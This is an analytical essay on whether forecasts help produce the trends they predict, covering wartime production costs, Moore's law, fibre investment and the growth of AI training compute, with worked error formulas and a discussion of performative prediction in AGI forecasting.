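To separate the effect of production experience on costs from the effect of time, we need a case in which production changed for reasons unrelated to falling costs. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses the Second World War as such a case. The armed forces ordered weapons because they needed them, not because they expected the weapons to get cheaper. By March 1942 the War Production Board had dropped price from its criteria for awarding contracts and put speed of delivery first.

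Orders also rose and fell with the fighting, so production did not follow an exponential curve. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the next spring. The hours of work per car kept falling anyway, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

Lafond and colleagues used three datasets to estimate how much of the fall in costs was associated with experience and how much with the passage of time.

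| Products | Measure of cost | Share due to time | Share due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, ships and vehicles (152 series) | Hours of work per unit | 33% | 67% |
| Military products of all kinds (523) | Cost per unit at two dates | 60% | 40% |
| Purchases by branches of the War Department | Contract prices | 54% | 46% |

Roughly half of the fall in costs therefore came from increased production. In the earlier example, costs fell by 10 per cent a year. If half of that fall came from growth in production, doubling that growth would make costs fall by 15 per cent a year.

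This supports one step in a self-fulfilling forecast. If a forecast of cheaper solar panels persuades a government to order more of them, the extra production should help make them cheaper. The study does not test whether forecasts lead to orders, since the war, rather than a forecast, prompted the orders it covers.

The result may not apply to chips, because chipmakers replace their designs and processes every few years, while wartime factories mostly made large numbers of a fixed design. The B-17 bomber, for example, kept one basic design after the first 134 of 6,981 aircraft. Lafond and colleagues also had no data on research spending, which grew quickly during the war and could have contributed to the cost reductions attributed to either experience or the time trend. The evidence from contract prices is fragile too, because the effect of experience disappeared when each branch could have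 its own time trend, though that estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect.

Expectations may even have influenced the data. Theodore Wright ran American aircraft production during the war, and the government used his law in negotiations with aircraft makers. If officials expected a manufacturer's costs to fall by a fifth with each doubling of output and pressed for a price to match, their forecast became the manufacturer's target. Aircraft account for 124 of the 152 series in the first row of the table.

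### When the published target changes

If forecasts set the pace of progress, the pace should change when the forecasts do. Three cases from the chip industry test this. New generations of chips arrived every two years after the 1997 roadmap set that schedule. But the rate at which line widths shrank barely changed after Moore revised his forecast in 1975, and firms did not slow down as forecast in 1999.

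This test is limited because forecasters usually change their targets in response to something they know about the technology, as Moore did in 1975. Sematech's 1992 push for a faster cycle is better evidence in this respect, because it was meant to help American firms compete. Flamm concludes that coordinating so many technologies around a two-year cycle "apparently succeeded" in raising the pace for over a decade. However, lithography also happened to become easier during those years.

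Meeting the dates did not guarantee the expected gains, either. Each new generation should halve the area of a transistor. Figures that Intel gave its shareholders in 2015 imply that the average area per transistor on its chips shrank by only 38 per cent with each generation from 130 to 22 nanometres, mainly because the wiring in its processors was becoming more complex. Intel kept to a two-year cycle, but the area per transistor fell by about 21 per cent a year, almost exactly the same rate as halving it every three years. Firms may find it easier to meet a published date than to deliver everything that people expected by then.

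### Firms with different expectations

Rival chipmakers face the same physics, so if those with different expectations progress at different speeds, physics cannot explain the difference. Intel's two-year pace in the early 1990s shows that the industry's three-year cycle was not a technical limit, at least for a firm catching up with the leaders.

Two decades later, Intel set more ambitious goals for its 10-nanometre process and fell behind TSMC, which took smaller steps. These two cases suggest that high expectations can speed a firm up when the next step is well understood and slow it down when it isn't. But these are only two cases, and the firms differed in skill, money and customers as well as expectations.

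When everyone in an industry believes the same forecast, there are no non-believers to compare them with. Friedman and Hanbicki (2021), in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics*, call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy but think it now holds computing back. They think engineers who judge everything by the number of transistors neglect other designs, and miss bigger improvements because they don't ask for them. They offer no test of this, but if they are right, the shared belief has kept some better computers from being built, and a graph of chip density could not show that loss.

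### Signs of a limit, a loss of belief and a shortage

It is often easier to work out why growth stopped than why it continued, because the possible causes leave different traces.

A technical limit stops every firm, however much each one spends. Spending should hold steady or even rise at first, while results stall. Customers cannot queue for the product because nobody can make it. Processor clock speeds fit this description well. Intel's 10-nanometre process shows that one firm's failure is not enough to establish a limit.

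When people lose faith in a trend, spending falls first. Projects end while the technology is still improving, and progress slows only later, because investments take time to come into use. Suppliers have idle capacity and prices fall. Firms that still believe in the trend can carry on unless they depend on firms that have left, as they did in the move to larger wafers. Spending on fibre collapsed in this way while traffic was still growing.

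A supply constraint produces high prices, long queues and full order books. Buyers want to spend more than they can, and growth picks up once new factories or power plants open. If growth doesn't pick up then, something else was holding it back. Queues alone do not show whether suppliers' doubts about demand contributed to the shortage. Rules like Ohio's are a useful test of this because they shift the risk to customers.

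The order of events can mislead because engineers who see a technical limit coming may stop before they reach it. When Intel cancelled its 7 GHz processor before selling one, for example, the decision might have looked to outsiders like a simple loss of confidence. A project can also end because it would cost more than it saves, even if it is technically possible and everyone involved is confident it would work.

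The table applies these signs to the seven cases. High confidence means new evidence is unlikely to overturn the reading, and low confidence means another reading is almost as plausible.

| Case | Main signs | Most likely reading | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, 1965–1991 | Research effort rose; Japanese firms kept pace without any known reliance on the forecast | The forecast shaped Intel's plans, but competition would have kept up most of the pace without it | Moderate |
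| Chip roadmaps, 1992–2016 | The cycle shortened after Sematech set a two-year goal, and stayed short when the 1999 roadmap forecast a slowdown | Joint planning added some speed, alongside rivalry and easier lithography | Low to moderate |
| Missed hardware targets | Clock speeds stalled at every firm; larger wafers failed once TSMC withdrew | A technical limit for clock speed; lost confidence in other firms, and doubtful savings, for wafers | High for clock speed, moderate for wafers |
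| Internet traffic, 1997–2001 | Fibre capacity soared, much of it stayed idle, and traffic kept its old rate | Belief drove construction but hardly affected traffic | High |
| AI training compute since 2018 | Purchases jumped after ChatGPT; by 2026 spending was outgrowing cloud revenue at two of three companies | Mostly a response to results until 2025, with expectations mattering more since | Moderate |
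| Suppliers of chips, memory and power | High memory prices, waits of years for turbines, customers reserving output in advance | A supply constraint, made worse by suppliers' earlier doubts | High for the constraint, low for the share due to doubt |
| Capability trends and AI laboratories | No laboratory is known to have set a budget by METR's graph; AI tools are speeding up research | The published trend has little direct effect on progress, though it may help companies raise money | Low to moderate |

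The interpretations of AI growth are the most likely to change, because that growth has not yet stopped. If the largest buyers cut their plans for 2027 while models were still improving and chips were still scarce, that would suggest a loss of belief in further growth. If they all kept spending and received the chips they had ordered, but none of their models improved, a technical limit would be the better explanation.

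## What this means for extrapolating AI trends

Anyone who extends a trend line assumes that whatever produced the line will continue. Roughly three-quarters of the growth in AI training compute comes from companies using more chips and running them for longer, and companies can change their spending plans much faster than chipmakers can change the rate at which chips improve. A smooth line doesn't show when such a change is coming, and its smoothness may even be misleading if expectations helped to produce the line.

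### Why a steady trend can end suddenly

Suppose an industry is growing by 25 per cent a year, but its technology is getting harder to improve. Each year for five years, the same effort yields one percentage point less growth than the year before. If firms don't react, growth falls to 20 per cent. But firms that treat 25 per cent as a target will spend more to make up the difference, as chipmakers paid for more and more research to keep up Moore's law. Growth then stays at 25 per cent until they can't or won't pay for the extra effort.

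If they stop paying in the fifth year, growth immediately falls to 20 per cent. In the growth model with a feedback strength of 0.6, it then keeps falling, because firms that see 20 per cent growth come to expect it, which lowers growth to 17 per cent. Growth eventually settles at 12.5 per cent. Just before the fall, a forecaster would have had four years of perfectly regular data.

Chips and fibre each show part of this pattern. The two-year chip cycle held while research effort rose, then ended within one generation for technical reasons, not because anyone had stopped believing it would continue. Investment in fibre collapsed when investors stopped believing the forecasts, though traffic was still growing.

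AI companies order chips and start building data centres a year or more before they need them, so forecasters who watch orders should see a loss of belief in continued growth earlier than those who watch finished data centres.

### How quickly forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond worked out how far wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. A forecaster estimates the average from the last *m* yearly changes and projects it *τ* years ahead. The expected squared error is then proportional to

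*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The first term is there because shocks accumulate. The second is there because the forecaster has estimated the average from limited data, and any mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast. With eight past observations, the formula gives 4 + 16/8 = 6 at four years and 8 + 64/8 = 16 at eight. The typical error is the square root, so it rises from about 2.4 times the size of a yearly shock to 4 times. (The full formula also has a multiplier for small samples, which is 1.4 here at every horizon.)

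To apply this to training compute, suppose for illustration that a typical shock changes its logarithm by 0.3, which puts a good year about 35 per cent above trend. The forecast would then typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.1 after four years and 3.3 after eight. The true shocks may be larger, because Farmer and Lafond found that the technologies that improved fastest were also the most erratic. The cost of DNA sequencing, for example, fell by more than half in an average year, and the typical shock was about as large as the trend.

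They tested the model by making more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, and comparing them with what happened. Errors grew with the forecast horizon about as much as the formula predicts. The squared errors were roughly twice as large as the simple version implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Using more years of data improved the forecasts by about as much as it should if each technology's average rate of improvement was constant. That is good evidence for extending trend lines, at least for costs.

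If belief collapsed, the average rate would no longer stay constant, as the forecast assumes. If the rate fell, the forecast would be further off every year, and a longer record would not help, since extra data reduce only the *τ*²/*m* term. The shocks might also stop being random, because one company's cuts could lead others to cut the following year.

Several trends in Farmer and Lafond's data broke, and the errors they measured include those breaks. But they studied what technologies cost to make or buy. A manufacturer still knows how to make a product cheaply after losing faith in it, while a company can halve its spending on AI if it loses confidence. Their record of successful forecasts is therefore less reassuring for training compute than for the price of solar panels.

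### Forecasting the parts separately

A forecaster can allow for a change in spending by dividing the trend into parts and asking how long each will last. For illustration, if training compute grows 5-fold a year and the performance a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold, higher spending and longer training runs must account for the remaining factor of 5/1.4, or about 3.6. If that factor fell to 1.5 while performance per dollar kept growing at the same rate, training compute would grow only 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1-fold a year.

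The largest training run listed in Epoch AI's summary of its research is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run grew fivefold each year, it would reach about 3.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP after four years. If it grew 2.1 times a year, it would reach about 9.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 32 times smaller. A more recent starting point would raise both figures but leave the ratio the same.

A 32-fold error is nearly five times the typical error in the earlier example with shocks of 0.3, and more than three times even if we double the squared error to allow for runs of good and bad years. The formula therefore makes the slower path look almost impossible, but it would happen if companies raised their combined spending and run length by half each year instead of more than tripling them. Epoch AI's range for past growth, 4 to 6 times a year, also understates the uncertainty. The ends of that range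 differ by a factor of five over four years, but the range describes how well the trend fits past data, not whether companies will keep paying for it.

More recent estimates let us separate the length of runs from the spending on chips. Epoch AI finds that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which there are economic reasons not to lengthen them further. Performance per dollar has lately grown 1.49 times a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, spending on the chips in each run would have to grow about 2.4 times a year.

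| What happens over four years | Growth per year | Largest run at the end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts keep growing | 5 times | 3.1 × 10²⁹ |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6 times | 8.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Runs stop getting longer and spending grows 1.5 times a year | 2.2 times | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Only performance per dollar keeps growing | 1.5 times | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

If training runs stopped getting longer, that alone would make the largest run almost four times smaller than the trend implies, even if confidence in AI held. Developers could make up for this by using more chips, but that would cost more. The last two rows may also be too high, because chip designers pay for research out of sales. If spending on chips slowed, chip performance might improve more slowly too.

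The supply of chips sets another limit. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5 times a year. Excluding the effect of longer runs, the computing power in the largest run grows about 3.6 times a year, so its share of the supply rises by a factor of about 1.4 each year. A run that used 3 per cent of the supply today would need about 12 per cent in four years and about half in eight. Epoch AI also argues that once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI chips, their total compute can grow only as fast as chip production, and that speeding up production would require dramatic economic changes.

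### Whether longer lead times will slow growth

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that growth in AI labs' compute would slow even if investors stayed optimistic. Its first reason was that nobody knows how much revenue a thousandfold increase in compute would bring, and a mistake on that scale would be extremely expensive. Investors should therefore prefer to expand perhaps tenfold at a time, checking what each step earns before paying for the next.

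Its second reason was that each step takes longer than the one before, because a larger laboratory needs things that take longer to build.

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
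| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, it would have reached a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it around 2035, which is equivalent to growth of about 1.5 times a year, as in the slower spending scenario above.

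The size of this delay depends mostly on whether companies wait for results. A trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or slightly less than two tenfold steps. If companies kept starting larger projects at the old rate, an extra year per step would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by less than two years and slow growth only to about 1.8 times a year. The delays would have to accumulate to reach five years, as they would if companies waited for each project to succeed before starting the next. The estimate of a year per step is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the essay, Epoch AI gives eight months and says four is plausible.

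Epoch AI itself raised several objections to its forecast of a slowdown. Investors might not need to wait for a product if tests became good enough to predict an AI model's earnings. Determined companies can also build faster. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes about two years. Governments could pay for a crash programme, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown because it doubted that these measures could shorten lead times enough.

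So far the largest buyers have been less cautious than the step-by-step investors Epoch AI expected. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised their combined capital spending by about 64 per cent in 2025, and their plans for 2026 imply a further rise of nearly 80 per cent, although cloud revenue at Amazon and Google has not kept pace. TSMC behaved more as Epoch AI expected, waiting for evidence of demand before expanding.

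Training compute has also kept growing fivefold a year. This is consistent with the essay, which concerned a laboratory's total compute and allowed for another year or two of fivefold growth in training runs as laboratories gave them a larger share of that total. The next few years will be a better test. One analyst expects the four companies to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027, which would be less than 40 per cent more than in 2026.

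### Accurate forecasts and the best ones to publish

A forecaster who expects spending to respond to the forecast has to decide what to publish. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which gave the field its name, distinguishes a forecast that fits the world it helped to create from the forecast that would score best if each possible forecast were judged against the world it would create.

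They illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose heads has a 60 per cent chance if the forecaster announces 50 per cent, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance. If the forecaster announces 62.5 per cent, the chance is also 62.5 per cent. Someone who checks this forecast against the results will find no reason to change it, so the paper calls it "performatively stable".

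Announcing 66.7 per cent would raise the chance of heads to only 63.3 per cent, so the forecast would be too high. Yet its average squared error, a common way to score forecasts, would be slightly lower, at 0.2333 instead of 0.2344, because the exaggeration makes heads more likely and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. The paper calls the forecast with the lowest error "performatively optimal".

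The difference can be much larger. Perdomo describes an event whose chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one percentage point below it otherwise. Switching at random between forecasts close to 50 per cent would again be right on average but nearly useless, whereas forecasting 0 or 100 per cent would be right 99 times out of 100.

Accuracy may not be a forecast's only goal. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict illness partly in order to prevent it. A forecast can also do harm by coming true. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives the example of a student who hears a prediction of a poor exam result, stops studying and does badly.

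In the growth model, a forecast of 25 per cent would come true. A chipmaker that wanted faster growth might prefer people to hear a forecast of 35 per cent, while someone worried about AI's dangers might prefer them to hear one below 25. Choosing a forecast for its effect is dishonest if the forecaster presents it as a best estimate, and it probably would not work for long, because firms would see the forecast miss every year.

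A conditional forecast avoids much of this problem. A forecaster can say how large the biggest training run will be if spending grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, and how large if it grows by a factor of 2.4, without predicting which will happen. Readers may still change their spending in response, but that changes which condition applies without making either forecast wrong.

### How forecasters handle the problem

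Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a report published by the research institute RAND in April 2026. They define AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They warn that such forecasts are "not neutral observations", because optimistic ones attract investment and pessimistic ones may reduce it. They see some benefit in this influence, since a shared timeline can help people coordinate safety research and regulation, as Moore's law helped chipmakers coordinate their plans. But they do not estimate how large the influence is. The report is a review of other work, and language models drafted most of it before researchers checked it.

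They recommend that forecasters say how their projections would change under different policies or levels of investment. Most forecasts don't do this.

The simplest approach is to extend the past trend, as METR does with time horizons and Epoch AI does with training compute. This suits forecasts of a year or two, because companies have already ordered most of the chips and started work on the buildings they will use in that time. It works less well over longer periods, because it assumes that spending will grow by itself.

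Other forecasters model the decision to invest. GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, calculates how much it would be worth spending on AI given what AI might earn. This is more useful for questions about five or ten years ahead, such as what would happen if AI earned half as much as expected. But the model's investors are not much like real ones. Their best course in the model is to invest $25 trillion in AI today, a result Epoch AI itself calls dubious, perhaps partly because the model does not explicitly include many of the delays in Epoch AI's lead-time argument.

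Forecasters can also predict what will happen if nobody slows down. The ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* in which the race continues can serve as such a forecast. These forecasts suit governments and safety researchers, who need to know what they might have to prevent. But readers may forget the condition. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of AGI by some date if nobody slows down, a 10 per cent chance if somebody does, and a 60 per cent chance that nobody will. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 per cent, well below the 50 per cent that readers might remember.

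### Whether agreement between forecasters is evidence

Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They call these methods independent and say that the agreement between them strengthens the signal. They later weaken this claim by warning that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

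We can calculate how much shared errors matter. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is *ρ*, the expected squared error of their average, as a fraction of one forecaster's, is

*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*

If ten forecasters have equal error variance and their errors are unrelated, the error variance of their average is 0.1 times that of a single forecaster. If they all rely on the same graph and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the figure is 0.82, so the average is hardly better than one forecast. Ten people who extend METR's curve therefore provide little more evidence than one, unless they have good separate reasons for thinking that the curve will continue or bend.

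Time horizons, training compute and AI companies' revenue are measured separately, so they are useful checks on one another's accuracy. They are weaker as separate evidence that growth will continue, because all three depend partly on continued spending and a large cut would probably slow them all. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment highly as a signal, while describing it as a measure of the industry's belief in near-term progress. If investors formed that belief by reading forecasts, treating their investment as separate support for those forecasts counts the same evidence twice.
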